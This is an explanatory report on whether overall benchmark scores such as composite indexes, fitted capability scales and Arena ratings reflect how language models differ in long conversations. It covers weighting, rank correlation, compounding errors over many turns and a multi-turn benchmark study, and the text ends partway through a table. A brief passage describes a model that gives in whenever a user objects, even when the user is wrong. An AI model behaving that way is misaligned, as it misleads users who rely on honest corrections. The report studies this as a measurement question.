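# Whether overall benchmark scores show how AI models differ in long conversations

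## What overall scores contain and what a long conversation demands

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and writes text in reply. Hundreds of them exist, and buyers, journalists and researchers usually compare them by an aggregate score, a single number that combines a model's results on many tasks or many votes. Composite indexes, leaderboard ratings and averages over a suite of tests are all aggregate scores. Much everyday use looks little like a test. Someone drafting a grant application, for example, sends many messages to the same model, and every reply has to fit what came before. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a long conversation can run to dozens or even hundreds of turns.

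Whether the overall score captures how models differ in long conversations depends on what went into the score and what "captures" means. People tend to leave both vague.

### How a test becomes a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Testers give each task to the model, grade its output by the rule and average the results. For a question with one right answer, the rule is simple. Testers can grade code by running it to see whether it works. Open-ended work is harder to grade, and testers often use an LLM judge for it, a second language model that grades the first one's output, usually against a written list of criteria.

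Benchmarks also differ in how they present the task. In a single-turn test, the model gets the whole task in one message and the grader looks at one reply. In a multi-turn test, the model must respond over several turns, with the earlier turns still available to it. Because human testers are slow and expensive, a language model often plays the other person in the conversation, such as a customer or patient. This is called a simulated user.

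No single benchmark is broad enough to rank models in general. The three main ways of combining many results into one number rest on quite different assumptions.

### A weighted mean: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The simplest way to produce an overall score is to add up weighted scores from several tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, does this in its Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

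| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Grading | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 business tasks that end in files | Elo rating from pairwise comparisons | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows in simulated office software | Share of objectives met; zero after a guardrail violation | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long documents | LLM judge; every criterion must pass | 5% |
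| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source code | Tests and an LLM judge | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks at a command line | Tests, pass or fail | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 research workflows at a command line | Tests, pass or fail | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 physics research problems | Official grading server | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | Accuracy (10%) and avoidance of made-up answers (5%) | 15% |
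| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level exam questions | A language model compares the answer with the key | 10% |

The arithmetic is easy to follow on one case. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports category scores for the model Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general questions. Their plain average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. (Small differences can arise because AA-Briefcase produces a rating that shifts as new models enter, and Artificial Analysis freezes the value it uses in the total.)

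Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* tags each test with the skills it draws on, and none of the nine is tagged "User Interaction". By the company's own labels, then, none of them involves a conversation with a user. Four tests outside the index do have the tag: HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations; EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, on business workflows; and two customer-service tests, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking. In the telecom test, the model and a simulated user have to coordinate their actions to fix a phone service. In the banking test, the model handles support requests using a large, unstructured knowledge base. Artificial Analysis now lists both customer-service tests as legacy evaluations.

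Until recently, the index included tests in which the model talks with a user. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test with the banking test and gave it 14% of the total. By version 4.3, later that year, the weight had fallen to 5%. Artificial Analysis then gave that 5% to AutomationBench-AA, in which the model works through office software without talking to anyone, so no part of the index involves a user anymore. The company wanted a broader range of workflows, private test questions that developers cannot train on, and tests that the best models had not yet mastered. These are sensible reasons, but none of them concerns conversation. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply directly to every use, but also calls it the most useful synthesis in existence.

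### A fitted scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted mean works only if every model has been run on every test. Models released years apart often have few tests in common, because a benchmark that was hard for the older model is trivial for the newer one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with item response theory, a method from school examinations that lets examiners compare pupils who took different exams. The research institute Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

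The assumption is that each model has one hidden number, its capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these combine as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. The same ten-point difference in capability therefore predicts a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The gap would be much smaller on a test that is very easy or very hard for both models.

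Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone, and publishes each model's capability with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current fit covers 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Where a model has several results on one benchmark, from different reasoning settings or providers, Epoch AI keeps the highest, so the index reflects models' best performance. The two customer-service tests that Artificial Analysis retired are not among the 59.

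Nobody picks the benchmarks' weights. A benchmark strongly affects a model's estimated capability when its slope is steep, its results are not too noisy, and the model is neither far above nor far below its difficulty. If someone added a conversational test that ranked the models quite differently from the other benchmarks, the formula could not represent the disagreement, because it has only one capability per model. The fit would tend to treat the new test as noisy or give it a shallow slope, so the test would barely change any model's score. Epoch AI calls the one-number assumption over-simplified and publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for conversation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model at 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

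### A rating from votes: Arena

Visitors grade the models on Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any message, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

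To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a coefficient ξ, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Two models with equal coefficients each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities follow the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with an opponent's strength in place of a test's difficulty. Fitting finds the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable.

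The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that the site was switching to Bradley–Terry because most AI models, unlike chess players, do not change between games, so the order of the votes should not matter. A tie counted as half a win and half a loss. Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which makes them look like chess ratings and has no other effect. On 22 November 2026, the overall text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527.

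Of these scores, Arena is the natural candidate for predicting how models do in long conversations, because it is the only one that comes from people talking to models and its text board is meant to show which model is best at "everyday chat". But the conversations behind the votes were short, averaging 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues had by January 2024. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site also draws new models after each vote, even when the visitor stays in the same chat, which limits how long one person talks to the same pair.

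Aggregate scores also sometimes disagree, so anyone who asks whether "the overall score" predicts something has to specify which score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index but was outside the top fifteen on Arena's November board, behind the considerably older Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a long conversation adds to a single task

A benchmark would present the grant application task all at once, with the funder's rules, the project, the budget and the word limit. In a conversation, the user might not remember to mention the word limit until the fifth message. Until then the model has to ask, wait or guess, and a guess can end up in the draft before anyone notices it was a guess.

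In a long conversation, a model has to keep following instructions that the user gives only once. "Keep every answer under 200 words" applies to the thirtieth reply as much as to the next one. The model also has to drop information that the user takes back. If the user says in the twelfth message that a partner organisation has dropped out, the model has to discard the partner's involvement and whatever followed from it, while keeping everything else. These demands are in tension, because a model that favours early instructions will handle the word limit well and the partner's withdrawal badly, while a model that always follows the latest message may do the reverse.

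The model must also handle pressure from the user. If the user insists that a correct sum in the budget is wrong, the model should recheck the sum and stand by it. But it should give way when the user is right, so it can't simply always stand firm or always agree.

The last demand comes from how chat systems work. A language model does not by itself remember previous turns, so each time the user writes, the software gives it the transcript so far as input. Much of that transcript is the model's own earlier replies, or its self-generated history. If the third reply contained a mistake, that mistake is part of the input for every later reply, and nothing distinguishes it from an established fact.

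The nine tests of the Artificial Analysis index cover some of what a long conversation demands. Six of them, with 70% of the weight, let the model use tools, and in long tasks of that kind the model works from a growing record of its own commands and their results. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task once the model has broken a guardrail, which is a fair test of whether the model still follows a rule after many steps. (Testers sometimes call these steps "turns". When Artificial Analysis raised a "turn limit" from 100 to 250 in June 2026, it meant steps by the model, with no person replying in between.) GDP.pdf requires the model to handle long input, but the input is a finished document that somebody else wrote. The index lacks a person for the model to talk with. An agent at a command line also learns things bit by bit, but it learns them by looking, and nobody remembers a requirement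 late, has second thoughts or argues.

The index may still be relevant to conversation despite the tests on its list, because a model that keeps track of a long coding job may well keep track of a long chat. Only measurement can show whether it does, and the result depends on what is measured.

### Three meanings of "capture"

People may want to know whether a model that ranks above another overall also ranks above it in long conversations. Rank correlation is the usual way to measure this. It is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the models. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they are barely related.

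As a small example, the table shows the top five models on Arena's overall leaderboard and how those five rank against each other on its leaderboard for software and IT questions, published the same day (Arena, 2026).

| Model | Overall score | Order | Software and IT score | Order | Difference in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1 | 1,549 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 2 | 1,548 | 2 | 0 |
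| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 3 | 1,541 | 4 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 4 | 1,545 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 5 | 1,534 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's ρ uses the difference between each model's ranks on the two boards. Here the squared differences sum to 2, so for five models ρ is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × (5² − 1)), or 0.9. Kendall's τ uses pairs of models. Five models form ten pairs, and nine of them are in the same order on both boards while one is not, so τ is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. Because the two statistics give different values for the same data, a ρ from one study should not be compared with a τ from another as if they were the same quantity.

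With so few models, a single swap in rank can change ρ a lot. If the first and last models had swapped places, instead of two neighbours, ρ would have been −0.6. The swap that did occur may mean nothing, since Neon and Muse Wonder have the same overall score to the nearest point.

Readers may also want to know whether the gaps between models' overall scores carry over to long conversations. The spread is the gap in points between the best and the worst model on the same measure. For these five models it is 20 points overall and 15 on software questions. (Arena uses "rank spread" to mean the range of ranks that a model could hold, given the uncertainty in the scores.) Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Suppose five models score 90, 89, 88, 87 and 86 on a single-turn test and 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 in conversation. The order is the same and ρ is exactly 1, but a buyer who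 treated the top two as equals based on the single-turn test would miss a ten-point difference in conversation. Comparing spreads takes some care, because a point on Arena, a point on Epoch AI's scale and a percentage point on a test are different units.

Finally, people may want to know how a model will behave. Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of long conversations, but one fails mostly by losing track of early instructions, while the other follows them but gives in whenever the user objects. Someone who wants honest criticism of a business plan should prefer the first, even though the scores are equal. Aggregate scores include a little information about behavior. For example, 5% of the Artificial Analysis index rewards models for not making up answers. But testers mostly measure behavior separately. Artificial Analysis tests how models communicate with AA-PersonalityBench, which judges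 30 traits, and doesn't include the results in its index. Even a perfect rank correlation could show only which model fails less often in conversation, so the user would still have to find out how it fails.

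## What averaging does to differences between models

An aggregate score can make a large difference between two models look small even when every test in it is sound. In a weighted mean, the gap between two models' totals is the sum of their gaps on the parts, each multiplied by that part's weight:

overall gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

Suppose one model beats another by 40 points on τ³-Banking, which tests conversations with customers, and ties with it on everything else. When the test had 14% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, that lead would have added 5.6 points to the model's total. At the later weight of 5%, it would have added 2 points, and a deficit of 13 or 14 points on a part with 15% of the weight would have cancelled it. The index no longer includes the test, so the lead now adds nothing. A reader who sees only the total also can't tell where the models differ,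 because a two-point lead might come from one small part or from all of them equally.

### What the parts have in common

The same arithmetic applies to a whole field of models. Take an index that averages K equally weighted parts. On each part the models' scores have standard deviation σ, which is roughly their typical distance from the mean. Any two parts have correlation r, which is near 1 if the models that do well on one part also do well on the other. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of K scores contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K². The variance of the overall score is therefore

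[Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²] / K² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/K)

and its standard deviation is σ√(r + (1 − r)/K).

If models' scores on each of nine parts have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between parts is r = 0.7, their overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.86σ, so the models differ almost as much overall as they do on any one part. If the parts are unrelated (r = 0), the figure is 0.33σ. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, a table for quality engineers, gives 3.078 standard deviations as the average gap between the highest and lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve. If σ is 10 points, the best and worst of ten models will therefore typically be 31 points apart on each part. Overall, they will be 26 points apart if r is 0.7 and 10 points apart if r is 0.

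Adding parts shrinks the term (1 − r)/K but does not change r. With a correlation of 0.7, the average of even a thousand parts would still have a standard deviation of 0.84σ. Averaging therefore hides only the differences between models that the parts do not share. If the models that are good at conversation are also good at everything else, an index that includes no conversations will still show most of the difference between them.

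Benchmark results share a lot of their variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models, and found one dominant factor that appears to be a proxy for model size. An overall score is therefore useful for comparing a small model with a huge one, but less useful for choosing among the top five, which are all strong in general. Suppose the correlation between parts, r, is 0.7 across the whole field, and looking only at the top models removes nine-tenths of the variance that the parts share but none of the rest. Then r falls to 0.19, and the standard deviation of the overall score falls from 0.86 to 0.53 times that of a single part.

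This matters most for an ability that the index leaves out. If a conversational test correlates with each of the nine parts as strongly as the parts correlate with each other, its correlation with their average is r / √(r + (1 − r)/K). In this example, the correlation is 0.82 across the whole field but only 0.36 among the top models. The index could therefore be a good guide to conversation for the first buyer, who is comparing the whole field, but a poor one for the second, who is choosing among the top models.

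### Why one part can spread wider than the whole

When models spread wider on one part than they do overall, the average may have hidden a real difference. Opposed strengths have this effect. One model might score 90 on keeping early instructions and 60 on accepting later corrections, and another might have the same scores the other way round. They are 30 points apart on each part, and both average 75. (In the formula, K = 2 and r = −1 give a standard deviation of zero.)

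Differences in difficulty between tests can produce the same pattern even when the models have no hidden strengths. The two models that Epoch AI's formula puts at 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI would score 98.5% and 99.8% on an easier, equally steep test of difficulty 120. Averaging the two tests gives a gap of 24 points, about half the gap on ARC-AGI, even though both tests measure the same ability. Likewise, a conversational subtask may separate models widely only because its difficulty is close to their level of ability. To show that it measures a separate ability, testers would have to find models that do better or worse on it than their overall scores predict.

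### How far apart equally good models score

Chance also widens the spread of models' scores on each part of a benchmark, especially parts with few items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score on yes/no items as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of successes and n is the number of items. The standard error is the typical size of the score's chance error. With 30 items and a true score of 50%, it is about 9 points. The highest and lowest scores among ten equally good models will then differ by 3.078 standard errors on average, or about 28 points.

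| Items | Standard error (points) | Average spread of ten equally good models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 28 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 15 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5 |

If a benchmark has ten subtasks of 30 items each, the scores of ten equally good models will span about 28 points on a typical subtask and 9 points on the total, purely by chance. Someone who picks out the subtask with the widest spread will find a gap of around 40 points between these models.

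These figures apply when each model gets its own random set of items. Models normally get the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores. If the models' scores on individual items correlate at 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons reduces the 28 points to about 20.

Grading several turns of the same conversation has the opposite effect. Those turns tend to succeed or fail together, so 30 conversations with ten graded turns each give less information than 300 independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that adjusting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to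 60% too small.

A spread in subtask scores is evidence of a difference between models only if it is clearly wider than equally good models would produce by chance, given the number of models and items. For ten models and 30 independent items, the spread would have to exceed about 41 points, which happens one time in twenty when the models are equally good. Even a spread that passes this test overstates the real one, because it includes variation from chance. Equally good models would differ by about 28 points on average, and variances add, so an observed spread of 45 points suggests a real spread of about √(45² − 28²), or 35 points.

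A spread in scores wider than chance would produce does not establish a ranking. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on the same 1,497 exam questions. Their scores spanned 5.3 points, while those of equally good models would span about 3 by chance, and a test of all six together confirmed that they were not equally good (p = 0.0005). But only three of the 15 possible pairs differed reliably after a correction for the number of comparisons.

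### Small differences over many turns

Short tests can also hide a difference between models. If a model handles each turn correctly with probability p, and errors in different turns are independent, it completes T turns without an error with probability p^T.

| Turns | Model with 99% per turn | Model with 97% per turn | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 17 |
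| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 13 |

A two-point gap between two models' accuracy on a single turn grows to a 39-point gap in how often they complete 50 turns without an error. In very long conversations the gap narrows again, because both models nearly always make an error somewhere. The models' order never changes, so rank correlation would not show these changes in the gap.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, its chance of completing the whole task falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance, that is 23 turns at 97% per turn, 69 turns at 99%, and 693 turns at 99.9%. Improvements that look negligible near the top of a benchmark can therefore multiply the length of conversation a model gets through without error. *Is there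 a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the same idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. If the risk of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

Sinha and colleagues state that their formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects an error. Real errors often violate all three assumptions.

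### Errors that models repair

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that AI agents made while using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. On tasks where all the models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, compared with 21% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may explain part of that gap, since they make both recovery and completion more likely.

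Differences in how often models repair their errors can reverse a ranking based on single replies. A model that is right on 99% of turns but never repairs an error would rank above one that is right on 97% of turns and repairs four out of five errors. But the second model has a 74% chance of getting through 50 turns without a lasting error, compared with 61% for the first, because it makes a lasting error on only 0.6% of turns.

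Agents may find it harder to recover from mistakes in a conversation than on a website, where a failed click often produces a visible error. *ASIWorld* (2026) tests agents in a simulated survival world. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error signal prompted them. In a chat, the user often has to point out the mistake and may not notice it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

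An unnoticed error can also cause others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that treat an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as correct and build on it, producing work that is consistent but wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This difference alone does not show that the first failure caused later ones, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and afterwards.

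Sinha and colleagues tested the effect directly. They gave each model a list of words with assigned numbers, then sent one word per turn and had the model add its number to a running total. Almost all the models were near perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its attempts. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the history was fully correct, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models, but errors in their own history still reduced it.

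Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not vulnerable to this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore be weaker in current models, which commonly reason first. But the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and earlier answers are easier to ignore when doing a sum than when working on a draft the user has been revising for an hour.

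### Why success rates at different lengths are hard to interpret

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on tasks of increasing length. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B both had perfect scores with four links, but with eight, GPT-4o-mini scored 20% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 87%. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 trials each, so smaller gaps in these results could easily be chance. Assuming a constant success rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

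A curve of success rate against task length can fit the data well and still mislead about what happens inside a task, because tasks differ. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis after a new analysis of success rates at different task lengths, and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot support this conclusion.

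When some conversations are harder than others, the average risk of error per turn can fall among those still free of errors, even though no conversation becomes safer. If a model is right on 99.5% of turns in the easy half of its conversations and 94.5% in the hard half, its average is 97%. The risk stays constant within each conversation, but the hard ones tend to go wrong early. After 50 turns, most of the conversations still free of errors are easy ones, and the average risk per turn among them is 0.9%, down from 3% at the start. Overall, 42% of conversations get through 50 turns without an error, while compounding the 97% average would predict 22%. Mittal's projections may reflect something similar. They put success on eight-step tasks at 42%, but compounding the reported average reliability of 0.61 per step would give only 2%.

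Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of 24 small calculations, or the same 24 followed by 24 more. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger drop when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

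This effect should not carry over directly to a chat, because the model cannot see messages the user hasn't sent yet. It could matter when a user opens with a long document. A result from Zhao is more relevant to chats. Errors returned to the short-task level when the second half of the chain became a separate task that started from the correct intermediate result. The same turn may therefore be easier in a fresh conversation than at the end of a long one, so raising a single-turn score to the fiftieth power cannot replace running the 50 turns.

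## Whether rankings carry over from single-turn tests to conversations

A buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need to run the 50 turns, because a single-turn test can rank the models correctly even if it gives the wrong success rate for every model.

### One factor runs through most benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for each pair, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that two models picked at random rank in the same order on both benchmarks with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At these medians, that probability is about 79%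 within a category and 74% across categories, so rankings carry over to a different category nearly as well as they do within one.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain all such correlations at once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the largest component captured about half the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, was higher for models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were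 all versions of Claude.

These results bear on conversation only if the tests behind them include conversations, and few do. None of the twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's largest component involves a simulated user. Haznitrama and colleagues included one that does, a customer-service test from the τ-Bench family. Its loading, or correlation with the common factor, was 0.82, which means it shared 67% of its variance (0.82 squared) with that factor. This fell between the shares for two single-turn tests, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (89%), and Humanity's Last Exam (59%). The remaining third of the customer-service test's variance could reflect a separate ability to hold a conversation, but it also includes chance and the peculiarities of that one test.

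*One Capability or Many?* (2026) offers broader evidence from 421 models, and its benchmarks include both of the customer-service tests that Artificial Analysis retired. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.79. Benchmarks of economically useful work, including the customer-service tests, correlated with academic exams almost as strongly as with each other.

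This is the best case for relying on an overall score. A model that ranks high overall will probably also rank high at customer service. But the link may come from skills other than conversation, since a customer-service agent also has to operate software and follow a company's rules, which other benchmarks test too. A benchmark's name can also be misleading about why models score differently on it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with each other.

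### How much of the agreement comes from release dates

Old models are worse than new ones at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes them will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete and includes results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). By contrast, Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

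In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimated the size of this effect for 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. After Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, with a mean of 0.71.

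So the common factor reflects more than the passage of time, but it may be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and none of these benchmarks involves a conversation.

Epoch AI also suggests two possible explanations for the common factor. One deep ability may underlie all tasks, so that improving it improves performance on everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. A model that scores better in mathematics should also be better at conversation if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, this will hold only as long as developers also train their models for conversation.

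### The same request with and without a conversation before it

Comparisons between benchmarks usually change the task along with the format. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same by adding a conversation on a related topic before each instruction in AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark. In a typical conversation, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, and finally asks for a commentator's description of the last seconds of a championship game. The conversations have up to eight user messages. A language model wrote the earlier user messages and an older version of GPT-4 wrote the replies, so every model tested continued from the same history.

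The final message always makes sense on its own, so the researchers could compare a model's reply at the end of a conversation with a reply to the same message sent alone. GPT-4.1 judged two comparisons. In the absolute comparison, the opponent was always GPT-4's reply to the message alone. In the self-comparison, it was the tested model's own reply to the message alone. A self-comparison score of 50% means the conversation made no difference overall, and a lower score means it made the model's replies worse.

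| Model | AlpacaEval (single-turn) | Absolute multi-turn win rate | Win rate against own single-turn replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
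| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

The models rank in almost the same order in the first two columns. The only differences are that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 swap places, as do Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 Nano. Spearman's ρ between these two columns is 0.98, but between the first column and the last it is only 0.39. Qwen 3 8B, seventh on AlpacaEval, is the only model whose replies improved after a conversation. GPT-5 Chat and Llama 3.1 8B, first and last on AlpacaEval, tie for sixth in the last column.

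Both correlations can hold because the columns measure different things. A model's absolute multi-turn score is its single-turn score plus whatever the conversation changed, while the self-comparison measures only the change. The single-turn scores of these ten models have a standard deviation of 25 points, but the changes have a standard deviation of only 3. A change that small can reorder two models that were already close, but it can't lift Llama 3.1 8B past GPT-5 Chat. A person choosing a model for conversations would normally want the absolute score, because a weak model is still weak even if conversation doesn't make it worse. The self-comparison is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model has a problem with conversations in particular.

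Even when models keep the same ranking, the gaps between them can change. Olmo 3.1 32B leads Qwen 3 8B by 10.4 points on AlpacaEval but by only 3.5 after a conversation. GPT-5 Chat's 5-point lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks to 1.4.

Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation of 0.39 precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The interval for the 0.98 correlation is much narrower, from about 0.90 to 0.99. The drop from AlpacaEval to the absolute score and the self-comparison are both meant to measure the effect of conversation, but they correlate at only about 0.5 across the ten models, which casts some doubt on how well either does so. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 2.4 points higher on the absolute score than on AlpacaEval, but in the self-comparison it lost to its own single-turn replies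 about 60% of the time. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the researchers corrected for reply length only in the first comparison, and LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers.

The near-perfect correlation may also be partly due to how undemanding the test is. The final message never depends on the earlier ones, so a model that ignored the whole conversation could still score well. Users never take anything back, reveal a requirement late or argue. And because GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, no model had to continue from its own mistakes. Graf and colleagues tested whether the quality of the history mattered by having the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write it instead. Scores moved by 2 points at most, and the order barely changed. But they tested only six versions of a single model, Olmo 3 7B, so this is little evidence of how different models would respond to a bad history.

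### Training that improves conversation and little else

Those versions of Olmo came from an experiment that bears on Epoch AI's question about the common factor. The researchers started with a model early in its training that scored 23.9 on AlpacaEval but only 10.0 on the absolute multi-turn comparison, then trained it further on 10,000 synthetic conversations.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
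| AlpacaEval | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Absolute multi-turn win rate | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| Win rate against own single-turn replies | 30.1 | 42.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.7 | 61.4 |

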